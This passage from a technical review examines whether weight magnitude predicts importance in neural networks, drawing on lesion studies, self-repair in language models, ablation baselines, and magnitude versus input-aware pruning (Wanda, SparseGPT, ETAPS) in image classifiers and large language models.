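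Fakhar and Hilgetag also measured how much each single lesion changed the correlations between the neurons' activities. Lesions that changed these correlations more also lowered the score more, but the size of the change in correlations was unrelated to the Shapley values. Two measures based on single lesions can therefore agree and still miss the same interactions.

### Influence without a strong direct connection

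A unit can also influence another through intermediate units. In *Causal Influences Decouple From Their Underlying Network Structure In Echo State Networks* (2022), the same research group measured how much each unit influences every other unit in an echo state network, a network with loops in which training changes only the weights to the output and the hidden weights keep their random starting values. In a well-tuned network, the units' influence on one another depended little on how they were connected. With the same wiring but poorly chosen settings, the direct connections determined the influence.

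*A Game Theoretical Framework for Quantifying Causes in Neural Networks*, an ICNS Hamburg talk about this work, describes a comparison between influence and connection strength. Although the network was sparse, every unit could influence others, often through intermediate units.

A small linear example shows how this can happen. Suppose unit A feeds unit B through a weight of 0.1. A also feeds a third unit through a weight of 0.9, and that unit feeds B through a weight of 0.8. Raising A by 1 raises B by 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.82, more than eight times the direct weight, but deleting the direct connection removes only 0.1 of this. The echo state result therefore concerns how well a direct weight predicts the total influence between two units. It doesn't show that deleting a large weight has little effect. Because training never adjusts the hidden weights, the result is also weak evidence about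 networks in which training makes useful weights large.

In the group's later study, *Downstream network transformations dissociate neural activity from causal functional contributions*, Fakhar, Dixit and colleagues (2024) looked at the output weights, which training does set. They used an echo state network with 36 tanh units to predict a chaotic sequence of numbers. They computed a Shapley value for each unit at every time step, so that the units' contributions added up to the network's output.

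A unit's activity was a poor guide to its contribution to the output. Unit 32 was almost inactive, with activations between −0.0003 and 0.007, but contributed a great deal. Output weights explained part of this difference. The unit with the largest output weight had a narrow range of activity but a wide range of contributions, while the unit with the smallest had a wide range of activity but a narrow range of contributions. The pattern held in 50 runs with different random starts.

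This result gives some support to the idea that large weights matter, but it mainly shows that a large weight amplifies its input. In a linear unit, for example, an input's contribution is its activation times the weight, so a large weight may be needed just to make up for a weak signal.

### Backups and counterweights in language models

Redundancy is also common in language models. Each attention head and each layer of ordinary units adds its output to a running total, and the model turns the final total into a score for every possible next word. When researchers ablate one part, later parts often change their outputs in a way that partly offsets the loss, which is known as self-repair.

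In a well-studied example, GPT-2 small, an early language model, is given a sentence in which Mary and John go to a store and John gives someone a drink. The model should continue with "Mary". *Conditional Co-Ablation* (Gong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) reports that the right name normally scores 2.57 points higher than the wrong one. Ablating the three attention heads that mainly write the right name changes this lead by only 0.28, or about 11%, because eight backup heads compensate. Ablating all eleven heads together does 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of their individual effects.

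Gong and colleagues prove that measurements on individual parts of an intact model can fail to distinguish an unused backup from an irrelevant part, because the two can have the same activation, slope and ablation effect. Similarly, cutting one connection at a time can't distinguish B from C in the three-connection example. To find the backups, they measure the effect of ablating each head both in the intact model and with the three main heads removed, then rank the heads by how much the effect grows. A randomly chosen backup ranked above a randomly chosen other head 94% of the time, compared with 67% for the best of the intact-model scores they tested. When they removed other sets of three heads that did similar damage, the figure fell to about 40%, no better than chance. The method needs only two ablation runs per head, plus two shared runs, so it takes far less computation than testing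 every combination, but it requires knowing which main parts to remove first.

McGrath and colleagues saw a later attention layer make up for an ablated one and named this the Hydra effect, after the mythical monster that grows new heads. Across 1,209 factual prompts, changes in later layers restored about 70% of the score lost through ablations in the middle layers. Layers of ordinary units also contributed to the recovery. They normally lower the score of the model's preferred word, but they lowered it less after the ablation. The model had been trained without dropout, a method that randomly switches units off during training, although an earlier theory had attributed self-repair to it.

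In *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, Rushing and Nanda (2024) studied individual attention heads on ordinary text. They define self-repair as the difference between the actual change in the right word's score and the change in the ablated head's direct contribution. If a head directly adds 0.5 to the score but ablating it lowers the score by only 0.2, self-repair is 0.3. They found self-repair in many later heads across several models, but the amount varied widely from word to word. Sometimes the repair exceeded the head's original contribution, so the ablation improved the prediction.

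Part of this repair is a side effect of normalization. Before computing the word scores, the model divides the running total by a measure of its size. Removing a head's output usually makes the total smaller, so the model divides by a smaller number and amplifies everything that remains. Rushing and Nanda estimate that this makes up for about 30% of a head's direct effect on average, though they treat the figure as rough.

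Another part comes from units that counteract earlier ones. Suppose a head adds 1 to a word's score and a later unit subtracts 0.7 in response. Ablating the head removes both effects, so the score falls by only 0.3. The later unit has only stopped subtracting, but it appears to have compensated for 0.7 of the loss.

Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that self-repair in general works this way. They had four language models judge true and false statements and found one or two units in each model that accounted for more than half of the verdict. They then varied the signal in these core units gradually instead of only removing it. Of 81 later components that the signal could reach, 68 responded roughly in proportion to the change, and 52 of those opposed the core units. Backups that switched on after damage would be expected to show a sudden jump instead.

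Ahmad and colleagues measured how closely the direction in which a core unit writes to the running total matches the direction from which a later component reads. This alignment also correlated with the strength of the component's response, with a rank correlation between 0.55 and 0.82 in the four models. The measure ignores the lengths of the two sets of weights, so the correlation reflects their pattern rather than their overall magnitude.

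It is unclear how far this explanation extends. Ahmad and colleagues chose components linked to words for truth and falsehood, and the straight line held only within the range of activations that occurs naturally. In the GPT-2 circuit with the backup heads, seven of the ten heads they could test followed the rule, and all seven opposed the signal. Ahmad and colleagues also attribute at most 4.5% of the compensation they examined to normalization, compared with Rushing and Nanda's 30%, but the two studies measured different parts on different tasks.

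### What to put in place of a missing part

Every ablation needs a replacement value, and the choice of value can change which parts seem important. Suppose a network adds the outputs of two parts, P and Q, and is always right when intact. On four equally common inputs, P produces 8, 10, 10 and 16, while Q produces −6, −2, 2 and 6. The table shows the average absolute error when only one part's output is replaced.

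| Replacement | Error after replacing P | Error after replacing Q |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | 11 | 4 |
| The part's mean | 2.5 | 4 |
| Its value on a randomly chosen input | 3 | 5 |
| The constant that minimizes the error | 2 | 4 |

P looks almost three times as important as Q when the replacement value is zero, but Q looks more important with any of the other replacements. This is because P is always large but varies little around its usual level. Replacing P with zero removes this usual level as well as the variation, and the other parts of a real network may depend on that level.

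*Extracting Interpretable Task-Specific Circuits from Large Language Models for Faster Inference* (2024) describes an attempt to keep only the parts of a language model needed for one task. The model needed more parts to perform well when the outputs of the removed parts were replaced with zero than when they were replaced with their means. Setting even an irrelevant part's output to zero can give later layers inputs unlike any they normally receive.

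The same problem affects normalization. For one head in a small language model, Rushing and Nanda looked at the 2% of words to which it contributed most. When they replaced the head's output with zero, normalization amplified the remaining signal in every case. It did so in 98.75% of cases when they used the mean output instead, and in 90.66% when they used outputs from other text. For another head, replacing the output with zero sometimes raised the correct word's score, even though the head had been raising that score. They recommend avoiding replacement with zero or keeping the normalization factor fixed.

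*Optimal ablation for interpretability* (2024) proposes using the constant that gives the lowest loss, as in the last row of the table. By definition, no other constant does less damage, and the paper proves that random values chosen without regard to the current input can't either. It argues that any constant removes all the information a part carries about the input, so any damage beyond the best constant's comes from passing misleading values to the rest of the network. However, finding the constant takes an extra optimization for each part, and the result still includes any compensation by later parts.

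Taking the replacement from another input is a form of activation patching. Researchers run the model on one input, save an activation, and insert it at the same place while the model processes a second input. The first input can be random, as in McGrath and colleagues' experiments, which used 15 alternative prompts for each ablation. It can also closely match the second but differ in one respect, such as a false version of a true statement. Patching then measures only the effect of what differs between the two inputs. If a part has the same activation on both, patching it changes nothing, even if the model relies heavily on that activation.

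Ahmad and colleagues place these replacements on a single scale. For a matched pair of inputs, +1 is the part's original value, −1 is its value on the other input, and 0 is the midpoint. Suppose a unit's activation is 4 on a true statement and 1 on the false version. The midpoint is 2.5, and patching moves the unit from +1 to −1. Setting the activation to zero moves it to about −1.67, which pushes the unit further towards "false" than the false statement does, rather than just removing the signal that the statement is true.

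Deleting a weight also replaces the connection's contribution, wx, with zero on every input. To replace the contribution with its mean instead, one could delete the weight and add w times the mean of x to the bias. Optimal Brain Surgeon makes the same adjustment when the bias is free to change, which is why it ranked the weights of 0.1 and 5 in the opposite order from Optimal Brain Damage.

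## Removing small and large weights from image classifiers

Fakhar and Hilgetag's network had 51 connections, few enough to test in tens of thousands of combinations. Image classifiers have millions of weights, so researchers usually score all of them and delete a large share at once. The most common score is magnitude, and its success in image classifiers is the best evidence that small weights tend to matter little.

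### Deleting nine tenths of the weights

In *Learning both Weights and Connections for Efficient Neural Networks*, Han, Tran and colleagues (2015) wanted to make image classifiers small enough to run on mobile devices. They trained a network, deleted every weight whose magnitude was below a threshold, and retrained the remaining weights from their current values. Each layer's threshold was a multiple of the standard deviation of that layer's weights.

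| Network | Weights before | Weights after | Error before | Error after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet-300-100 (MNIST digits) | 267,000 | 22,000 | 1.64% | 1.59% |
| LeNet-5 (MNIST digits) | 431,000 | 36,000 | 0.80% | 0.77% |
| AlexNet (ImageNet photographs) | 61 million | 6.7 million | 42.78% | 42.77% |
| VGG-16 (ImageNet photographs) | 138 million | 10.3 million | 31.50% | 31.34% |

These figures partly reflect the design of the networks. In a fully connected layer, every unit receives every output of the previous layer, which requires a huge number of weights. AlexNet's three fully connected layers held about 59 million of its 61 million weights, and Han and colleagues kept only 9% to 25% of the weights in each. A convolutional layer needs far fewer weights because it applies the same small filters across the whole image. Han and colleagues kept between 35% and 84% of the weights in each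 of these layers, and the first was the most sensitive to deletion.

*The Lottery Ticket Hypothesis* (Frankle and Carbin, 2018) used the same rule for a different purpose. After deleting the smallest weights, Frankle and Carbin reset the others to the random values they had before training, then trained the smaller network from there. On MNIST, a network with 21% of its weights left reached its lowest validation loss 38% earlier than the full network. With 3.6% left, it still did about as well as the full one. They call such a smaller network a winning ticket, because its starting values happen to make it train well. When they gave the same 21% of connections new random values, training took 2.5 times as long and accuracy was half a percentage point lower.

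*Implicit Regularization and Generalization in Overparameterized Neural Networks* (2026) repeats the experiment on CIFAR-10, a set of 60,000 small photographs in ten classes. The full network classified 84.87% of test images correctly. With only a tenth of its weights, the network classified 83.72% correctly when trained from the weights' original starting values and 80.92% when trained from new ones.

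The magnitudes of the trained weights therefore help to find a good set of connections even when the trained values are thrown away. *Deconstructing Lottery Tickets* (2019) found that keeping the weights whose magnitude had grown most during training worked about as well as keeping the largest. The paper attributes this to both rules tending to zero out weights that were already heading towards zero, so that the deletion itself acts like a form of training. *Toy Combinatorial Interpretability Models Reveal Lottery Tickets in Early Feature Space* (2026) found that, in small artificial tasks, training gradually builds the structure it needs into the order of the magnitudes, so magnitude is a strong guide late in training but a weaker one early on.

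Gale, Elsen and Hooker (2019) ran the largest early comparison of pruning methods, reported in *The State of Sparsity in Deep Neural Networks*. In more than 4,000 experiments, they pruned a translation model and ResNet-50, an image classifier without AlexNet's huge fully connected layers. They compared magnitude pruning with random deletion and two more complex methods. Variational dropout learns how much random noise each weight can tolerate and deletes the weights that tolerate the most, while L0 regularization penalizes the number of nonzero weights.

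On the translation model, the complex methods did best at low and moderate levels of deletion, and magnitude pruning did best at high levels. On ResNet-50, L0 regularization never produced a usable pruned network, and variational dropout at first matched or beat magnitude pruning. Gale and colleagues then left the first layer intact, pruned the last layer less heavily and trained for 1.5 times as long. With these changes, magnitude pruning did best at all but the highest levels. With 80% of the weights deleted, its accuracy was 76.52%, compared with 76.69% for the unpruned network. The unpruned network was trained for less time, so the comparison slightly favors pruning.

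Gale and colleagues could not reproduce winning tickets in either of these larger networks. In his thesis *The Lottery Ticket Hypothesis*, which has the same main title as the paper, Frankle found that typical vision networks do contain such subsets from an early point in training. To find them, he reset the weights to their values at that point instead of their initial values.

Magnitude is still the standard criterion for choosing which weights to remove. *Optimal Pruning for Neural Architectures using Fisher Information Distances* (September 2026) calls it "the workhorse of the field". *Finding Sparse Subnetworks in One Training Cycle via Progressive Magnitude-Based Pruning* (2026) deletes the smallest weights gradually during a single training run. In tests on MNIST and CIFAR-10, accuracy stayed within 0.1 percentage points of the intact network's with 70% to 85% of the weights removed.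 Accuracy losses are larger on ImageNet. *Pruning Deep Neural Networks via the Marchenko–Pastur Distribution* (2026) combines magnitude with another score and retrains only briefly. ResNet-50 pruned this way lost 0.37 percentage points with half its weights removed and 1.98 points with 70% removed.

### Weight decay and retraining

Weight decay, the penalty on squared weights, can explain much of this success. If the penalty on a weight w is λw²/2, each training step multiplies the weight by a number slightly below 1 and also adjusts it to reduce the loss. A weight that has no effect on the loss only shrinks. With a learning rate of 0.1 and λ = 0.0005, it is multiplied by 0.99995 at each step, and less than 1% of it is left after 100,000 steps.

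For a weight that the loss does depend on, the two forces balance. If the loss alone would be lowest at w₀ and has curvature h there, the loss and the penalty together are lowest at

w = w₀ × h / (h + λ)

The weight stays close to w₀ when the curvature is much larger than λ and ends up near zero when the curvature is much smaller. The earlier example compared a weight of 2 with a curvature of 0.01 and a weight of 0.5 with a curvature of 4. The first weight was larger, but deleting the second did 25 times as much damage. If these were the values without a penalty, training with λ = 0.1 would move them to about 0.18 and 0.49, and ranking them by magnitude would then give the same order as ranking them by saliency. The example uses an unusually strong penalty and ignores interactions between weights, but it shows how weight decay can make a weight's magnitude reflect the curvature.

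A weight's magnitude can reflect the inputs in the same way. In Han and colleagues' digit network, most of the surviving first-layer weights came from pixels near the centre of the image, where the digits are. Pixels near the edges are almost always zero. The slope of the loss with respect to a weight is proportional to the weight's input, so the loss gradient barely changes the weights from those pixels, and the penalty shrinks them.

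In *Post-Training Neural Network Pruning using Graph Curvature*, Tan, Sia and colleagues (2026) trained versions of one image classifier on CIFAR-10 with three strengths of weight decay, then deleted weights in order of their magnitude without retraining. Stronger weight decay let them delete many more weights before accuracy fell, but it also tended to lower the accuracy of the intact network and to require more training.

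In networks trained without weight decay, the paper's score did clearly better than magnitude. The score uses the network's activations on a few example images to find connections that act as bottlenecks. Even without weight decay, deleting weights by magnitude removed 43.6% of them before accuracy fell by 2.5 percentage points. On CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with 100 classes, the paper's score was far better even though training had included weight decay, so weight decay doesn't always make magnitude a good guide to which weights matter. Ranking the weights by magnitude took 0.01 seconds, while the paper's score took about 18 minutes per example image.

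Han and colleagues found that an L1 penalty, which pushes more weights close to zero, gave better accuracy than the ordinary squared penalty immediately after deletion, but worse accuracy after retraining.

Retraining is the other main reason magnitude pruning works so well. Without it, Han and colleagues could delete about half of AlexNet's weights with no loss of accuracy. One round of deletion and retraining raised this to 80%, and repeated rounds raised it to 89%. The retraining took 173 hours, more than twice as long as AlexNet's original training.

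As in Asiaee's test, accuracy after retraining is weak evidence about which weights mattered before it. Gale and colleagues found that even random deletion during training gave "surprisingly reasonable results" on the translation model, which they attributed to the model's ability to recover. *One Shot vs. Iterative* (2025) compares several scores for choosing which weights to delete, including magnitude and one based on the Hessian. With suitable retraining, a single deletion worked best at moderate compression and repeated rounds worked best at high compression, largely regardless of the score used.

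### Deletion without retraining

In *Signal Collapse in One-Shot Pruning*, Saikumar and Varghese (2025) tested the choice of which weights to delete separately from the adjustment of the weights that remain. They deleted weights from MobileNet, a small ImageNet classifier, choosing them either by magnitude or by one of three modern methods derived from Optimal Brain Surgeon. When they left the remaining weights unchanged, the three methods improved accuracy over magnitude by at most about 2%, and random deletion was far worse than any of them. One of the three, CHITA, selected nearly the same weights as magnitude. When they chose weights by magnitude and then adjusted the remaining ones as Optimal Brain Surgeon does, accuracy was about as good as with the full methods.

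Much of the damage came from batch normalization. Deleting weights makes a unit's sums vary less, but the network still divides them by the standard deviation it stored before the deletion, so the activations passed to the next layer vary too little. If each of 25 layers keeps 90% of the variance, only about 7% is left at the end. One small network with 90% of its weights deleted put more than 99% of test images in the same class.

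Saikumar and Varghese recalculated the stored means and standard deviations on 6,400 training images and left every weight as it was.

| MobileNet weights deleted | Magnitude | Magnitude, statistics recalculated | CHITA, weights adjusted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 69.2% | 71.6% | 71.5% |
| 60% | 41.9% | 67.8% | 67.3% |
| 70% | 6.8% | 61.5% | 59.4% |
| 80% | 0.1% | 43.4% | 29.8% |

The intact network's accuracy was 72.0%. With 80% of the weights deleted, the recalculation recovered about 43 of the 72 percentage points lost. Accuracy can therefore drop sharply after deletion because the rest of the network receives signals on the wrong scale, as happened with normalization in language models, rather than because the deleted weights carried information it needed. In a much larger classifier, ResNeXt-101, the same recalculation raised accuracy from 4.1% to 78.9% with 80% of the weights deleted.

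These experiments support using magnitude to choose which weights to delete. They provide less evidence about whether the largest weights are the most influential, because none of them involved deleting large weights and keeping small ones.

### Are the largest weights the most important ones?

Chen, Yin and colleagues (July 2026), in *Are the High-Weight Neurons the Important Ones in Image Classification Neural Networks?*, examined both the smallest and the largest weights. They use "neurons" to mean single weights. They trained LeNet-5, ResNet-18 and ResNet-50 on CIFAR-10 and on Mini-ImageNet, which has 60,000 photographs in 100 classes. They then ranked all of a network's weights by magnitude in a single list and divided it into tenths.

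The first test ranked weights by how much deleting each one individually affected test accuracy. On CIFAR-10, about 25% of the largest tenth of weights were also in the most influential tenth, compared with the 10% expected if the two rankings were unrelated. Roughly three quarters of the most influential tenth were therefore not among the largest tenth.

Their printed formula for the overlap cannot be the one they used for their plots. For each tenth, it takes the number of weights the two rankings share down to the end of that tenth, subtracts the number they share down to the end of the previous tenth, and divides by the number of weights in a tenth. The result can exceed 1, although they state that it cannot. Suppose the order by magnitude is A, B, C, D, the order by effect is C, D, A, B, and each interval holds two weights. The top halves share no weights and the full lists share all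 four, so the second interval scores (4 − 0) / 2 = 2.

With ten intervals, the formula always gives an average of 1, but the highest value in the plots is about 0.25. So the plots probably show the share of weights that fall in the same tenth of both rankings. For the top tenth, this share and the formula give the same number, so the 25% figure doesn't depend on which one the plots show.

Noise is a more serious problem. The CIFAR-10 test set had 6,000 images, so accuracy can change only in steps of about 0.017 percentage points. Deleting one of ResNet-18's roughly 12 million weights probably changes the answer on few or no images. Huge numbers of weights must then have the same measured effect, so their ranking is largely arbitrary. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the changes are close to noise in large networks and consider the ranking most reliable for LeNet-5.

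Random errors in the ranking by effect pull the overlap towards 10%, so the true agreement may be higher than 25%. In another experiment, with LeNet on charts of futures prices, the overlap in the top tenth was 42%. However, that network was right only about 55% of the time, which leaves little accuracy for any weight to affect. Measuring the change in loss instead of accuracy would have broken many of the ties.

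### Nudging each tenth

In the second test, Chen and colleagues changed all the weights in one tenth together, by adding or subtracting a fixed amount or by multiplying or dividing by a fixed factor. For the random control, they applied the same change to a randomly chosen tenth of the weights. The table shows two of the four operations for ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10.

| Weights changed, by magnitude | Effect of adding ("plus") | Effect of dividing ("divide") |
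|---|---|---|
| Largest tenth | 45.18 | 79.33 |
| 10–20% | 14.70 | 3.89 |
| 20–30% | 10.29 | 2.11 |
| 30–40% | 6.40 | 1.93 |
| 40–50% | 5.01 | 1.81 |
| 50–60% | 3.54 | 1.55 |
| 60–70% | 2.97 | 1.66 |
| 70–80% | 2.31 | 1.52 |
| 80–90% | 1.99 | 1.37 |
| Smallest tenth | 1.27 | 1.51 |
| Random tenth | 6.33 | 3.33 |

These numbers look like shares of a total, although Chen and colleagues label them as percentage points of lost accuracy. Each column adds up to 100, including the random control. On Mini-ImageNet, one entry is 72, but the plots suggest that the intact network was right only about 40% of the time. Entries within a column can still be compared, and they show that adding the same amount to the largest tenth of the weights did about 36 times as much damage as adding it to the smallest tenth.

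Chen and colleagues point out that the result for division is weak evidence about importance, because a proportional change is largest for the largest weights. If a network's weights followed a normal distribution, the largest tenth by magnitude would account for about 44% of the sum of squared changes and the smallest tenth for about 0.05%. Changing the largest tenth would then cause most of the damage even if the network were equally sensitive to a fixed change in any weight.

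Adding a fixed amount avoids this problem, and the effect falls at every step from the largest tenth of weights to the smallest. The same is true for subtraction. These two rows of the table fit a steady relationship between magnitude and importance, although Chen and colleagues conclude that their work does not support one.

The size of the weights may not cause this difference in sensitivity, though. In a linear unit, the effect of adding a fixed amount to a weight depends on the input, not the weight's size. If large weights are more sensitive to such a change, they must tend to be where inputs are stronger or where later layers amplify the effect.

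One likely reason is that the weights were ranked across the whole network. Layers whose units have many inputs usually start training with smaller weights, which keeps the sums of their weighted inputs at a similar size. Under a common rule, the weights of a unit with 100 inputs start out ten times as large as those of a unit with 10,000. The largest tenth may therefore come mostly from certain layers, so the test may partly compare layers instead of weights. Rescaling shows that these differences can be arbitrary. Han and colleagues avoided the problem by giving each layer its own threshold, and Frankle and Carbin ranked weights within each layer in their smaller networks. Tan and colleagues found that pruning by a single magnitude ranking can delete an entire layer.

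Results for the other networks and datasets are less regular. For ResNet-50 on Mini-ImageNet, adding a fixed amount to the smallest tenth of weights had more effect than adding it to any other tenth except the top two, and about twice the effect of the random control. For ResNet-18 on Mini-ImageNet, subtraction did more damage in three of the lower tenths than in the top one, but all three have the same value, 21.37. Accuracy may have fallen to the same minimum in each case, or the table may contain an error. Chen and colleagues do not estimate how much the results vary between runs, so small differences between tenths mean little.

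### Deleting the largest weights and retraining

In the third test, Chen and colleagues deleted a whole tenth, kept its weights at zero and retrained the rest of the network for 20 passes through the training data. The two ResNets recovered after losing any tenth except the one with the largest weights. The number of weights removed can't explain this difference, because every tenth contains the same number.

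It is unclear how badly removing the largest tenth of the weights damaged the classifiers. According to the paper's abstract, accuracy fell to 10% to 20% below the original level. According to the results section, both ResNets fell to about 10% accuracy on CIFAR-10, which is chance level. The plots suggest an original accuracy of up to about 80%, so that would be a drop of roughly 70 points. LeNet-5 also got worse but stayed above chance.

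Within the largest tenth of weights, the lasting damage to the ResNets came from deleting a narrow band around the top 0.1%. The ResNets recovered almost fully when other bands of large weights were deleted. A network can apparently do without most of its large weights if it has time to adjust, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that every large weight is important.

The narrow band might consist of batch normalization scales rather than ordinary connection weights. Batch normalization normalizes each channel (the output of one filter), then multiplies it by a learned scale and adds a learned shift. The scales often start at 1, which is far larger than most filter weights, so they would rank near the top by magnitude. Gale and colleagues count batch normalization and biases together as 0.21% of all trained numbers in ResNet-50, and scales make up about half of that, or 0.1%. Setting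 a scale to zero removes all information about the image from the channel's output, and keeping it at zero prevents recovery.

This would also explain why LeNet-5, which usually has no batch normalization, was harmed less, but it remains a conjecture. Chen and colleagues say they excluded biases but do not mention scales, and their notation covers only filter weights and biases. Repeating the test with the scales left unchanged would show whether the explanation is correct.

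If the band does consist of connection weights, the study supports a narrow version of the assumption about magnitude, namely that a very small group of the largest weights is indispensable and that the largest tenth is more sensitive than any other tenth in most of the tests. It gives little support to ranking individual weights by magnitude, although noise makes the 25% overlap an uncertain measure of how bad that ranking is.

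A low overlap between the largest and the most influential weights is compatible with Han and colleagues' success in deleting nine tenths of the weights. If only a quarter of the most influential weights are among the largest tenth, keeping only that tenth deletes the other three quarters. Removing any one of these from a finished network affects accuracy, but retraining can adjust the remaining weights to compensate. Pruning by magnitude therefore doesn't need to identify the most influential weights, as long as it keeps enough useful ones for the network to recover.

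## Weight size and input size in language models

Magnitude pruning works much less well in large language models than in image classifiers. One reason is that researchers often skip the retraining that would repair the damage from pruning, because it takes so much computation. Another is that the inputs to a language model's weights differ enormously in size.

### Outlier channels

A language model represents each token (a word or part of a word) as a list of thousands of numbers, which each layer reads and updates. Each position in the list is called a channel. *LLM.int8()* (2022) examined models with up to 13 billion weights and found that a few channels in the larger ones hold exceptionally large values. In these larger models, the outliers occur in every layer and at about 75% of token positions. The paper found them in models trained with three different software frameworks, so a bug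 is unlikely to be the cause.

In *A Simple and Effective Pruning Approach for Large Language Models*, Sun, Liu and colleagues (2023) report that the outliers are about 100 times the typical value and appear once a model reaches about 6 billion weights. A weight of 0.05 on an outlier channel can therefore contribute as much as a weight of 5 on an ordinary one. Setting the outliers to zero makes a model's predictions much worse. The paper's pruning method, Wanda, takes the size of the input into account.

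### From squared error to a score

Wanda's score follows from the squared error of one linear layer. Let Wᵢⱼ be the weight from input j to output i, and Xₜⱼ the value of input j on token t. Then

output i on token t = Σⱼ WᵢⱼXₜⱼ

Deleting Wᵢⱼ removes WᵢⱼXₜⱼ from output i and leaves the other outputs unchanged. Summed over all tokens, the squared error is

Σₜ (WᵢⱼXₜⱼ)² = Wᵢⱼ² Σₜ Xₜⱼ² = (|Wᵢⱼ| × ‖Xⱼ‖)²

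where ‖Xⱼ‖, the norm of input j, is the square root of the sum of its squared values. Taking the square root of the error doesn't change the ranking, so the score is

Wanda score of Wᵢⱼ = |Wᵢⱼ| × ‖Xⱼ‖

This is exact for a single deletion. Deleting two weights into the same output, Wᵢⱼ and Wᵢₖ, adds a cross term, 2WᵢⱼWᵢₖ Σₜ XₜⱼXₜₖ, which Wanda omits. Optimal Brain Damage also omits cross terms, but for the loss of the whole network instead of the output of one layer.

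*AWP* (Liu, Koike-Akino and colleagues, 2025) contrasts magnitude pruning, which keeps the weight matrix as close as possible to the original, with methods like Wanda, which aim to keep the layer's output close to the original. Like path products and saliency, the Wanda score doesn't change under rescaling.

### A small matrix

Suppose a layer has four inputs and two outputs, A and B, and we want to delete half the weights into each output. The first input is an outlier channel.

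| | Input 1 | Input 2 | Input 3 | Input 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Values on two tokens | 60, 80 | 0.6, −0.8 | 1.2, 1.6 | −1.6, 1.2 |
| Norm | 100 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Weights into A | 0.1 | −2 | 0.5 | 1.5 |
| Wanda scores for A | 10 | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| Weights into B | 0.005 | 1 | −0.8 | 0.3 |
| Wanda scores for B | 0.5 | 1 | 1.6 | 0.6 |

For output A, magnitude pruning deletes the weights 0.1 and 0.5, while Wanda deletes 0.5 and −2, the largest weight in the matrix by magnitude. Before pruning, output A is 3.0 on the first token and 12.2 on the second. Magnitude pruning changes these values to −3.6 and 3.4, a total squared error of 121. Wanda changes them to 3.6 and 9.8, a total squared error of 6.12. The squared scores of the two weights Wanda deletes add up to 5, and the cross term accounts for the other 1.12.

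For output B, both methods delete 0.005 and 0.3. A weight on an outlier channel can still be too small to matter.

If Wanda ranked all eight weights together, it would delete three from B and only one from A, and the squared scores of the deleted weights would add up to 2.6 instead of 5.6. But a smaller error in one layer's output doesn't guarantee a better model. When Sun and colleagues deleted half the weights of LLaMA-7B, deleting the same share from every output gave a perplexity of 7.26, better than the 7.95 they got by ranking weights across each layer. In image classifiers, they did not see the same benefit from deleting equal shares.

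### Wanda and magnitude at 50%

Sun and colleagues measured the input norms on 128 passages of web text, deleted half the weights, and left the others unchanged. The table gives the perplexities they reported in 2023.

| Model | Intact | Magnitude | Wanda | SparseGPT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-7B | 5.68 | 17.29 | 7.26 | 7.22 |
| LLaMA-13B | 5.09 | 20.21 | 6.15 | 6.21 |
| LLaMA-65B | 3.56 | 5.90 | 4.57 | 4.57 |
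| LLaMA-2-7B | 5.12 | 14.89 | 6.42 | 6.51 |
| LLaMA-2-70B | 3.12 | 4.98 | 3.98 | 3.98 |

Wanda roughly matched SparseGPT, which also adjusts the remaining weights. Computing Wanda's scores for LLaMA-7B took about half a second, compared with 203 seconds for SparseGPT.

In another test on LLaMA-7B, pruning by magnitude worked much better when each weight was compared only with others that carry the same input. Perplexity fell from 17.29 to 8.86, which closes more than four fifths of the gap to Wanda without using any data. Weights that carry the same input share that input's norm, so magnitude and Wanda rank them identically. Magnitude is therefore a reasonable guide within a channel, and most of its failure here comes from comparing weights across channels.

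Which weights were removed also mattered more than whether the remaining weights were adjusted. Adjustment after magnitude pruning lowered perplexity only to 12.56, far above the 7.26 that Wanda reached without adjustment. After Wanda pruning, adjustment made no useful difference with 50% of the weights removed, but with 70% removed it lowered perplexity from 84.5 to 29.7.

Extreme outliers can't be the whole explanation, because magnitude pruning also badly damaged the OPT model with 125 million weights, which is far smaller than the models in which such outliers emerge. In *Prune Gradually, Adapt Sparsely*, deleting half of that model's weights raised its perplexity to 39 with Wanda and to 200 with magnitude pruning. More moderate differences between inputs are apparently enough to make magnitude misleading.

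### Newer scores and heavier pruning

Magnitude pruning still does worse than Wanda on newer models. In *The Sparsity Whisperer*, Kong, Subramanian and colleagues (2026) deleted half the weights of Llama 3.1 8B. Perplexity rose from 5.84 to 150.9 with magnitude pruning, 8.76 with Wanda and 7.80 with SparseGPT. For the 405B version, it rose from 1.34 to 40.27 with magnitude pruning and 2.75 with Wanda.

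Wisp, a newer score from Kong and colleagues, outperforms Wanda. It replaces the norm of each input with the norm of that input's differences between randomly paired tokens. The average squared difference between two independent values is twice the variance, so Wisp is in effect |w| times the input's standard deviation. It therefore ranks weights as variance share does in a linear unit. A channel that always stays near 100 gets a high Wanda score but a low Wisp score.

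With 65% of Llama 2 7B's weights deleted, perplexity was 18.8 with Wanda and 14.6 with Wisp, even though Wisp does not replace the constant part of the deleted contributions. Kong and colleagues use the new score only for the two weighted sums inside each gated unit. It did slightly worse than Wanda for the weights that carry the unit's output onward.

All the scores used to delete weights in a single round fail when the share of deleted weights is high enough. *Prune Gradually, Adapt Sparsely* compares these scores on LLaMA-2-7B with its own method, ETAPS, which deletes weights in stages and trains a small part of the remaining weights between stages. The intact model's perplexity in this test was 5.47.

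| Weights deleted | Magnitude | Wanda | SparseGPT | ETAPS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 16.0 | 6.9 | 7.0 | 6.7 |
| 60% | 1,920 | 10.8 | 10.2 | 7.7 |
| 70% | about 50,000 | 77.1 | 27.8 | 11.0 |
| 80% | about 110,000 | 2,226 | 119 | 14.2 |
| 90% | about 48,000 | 6,477 | 1,369 | 21.0 |

ETAPS uses far more data and computation than the others. It scores each weight by its magnitude times the average absolute slope of the loss. The paper also tried magnitude alone in the same gradual procedure. With half the weights of LLaMA-3.2-3B deleted, perplexity was 11.2 with magnitude and 10.1 with the full score, compared with 138.6 for magnitude pruning in one step. As in image classifiers, magnitude does much better when training can repair the damage. But with 90% of the weights deleted, magnitude did much worse than the full score, with a perplexity of 58.0 compared with 36.0.

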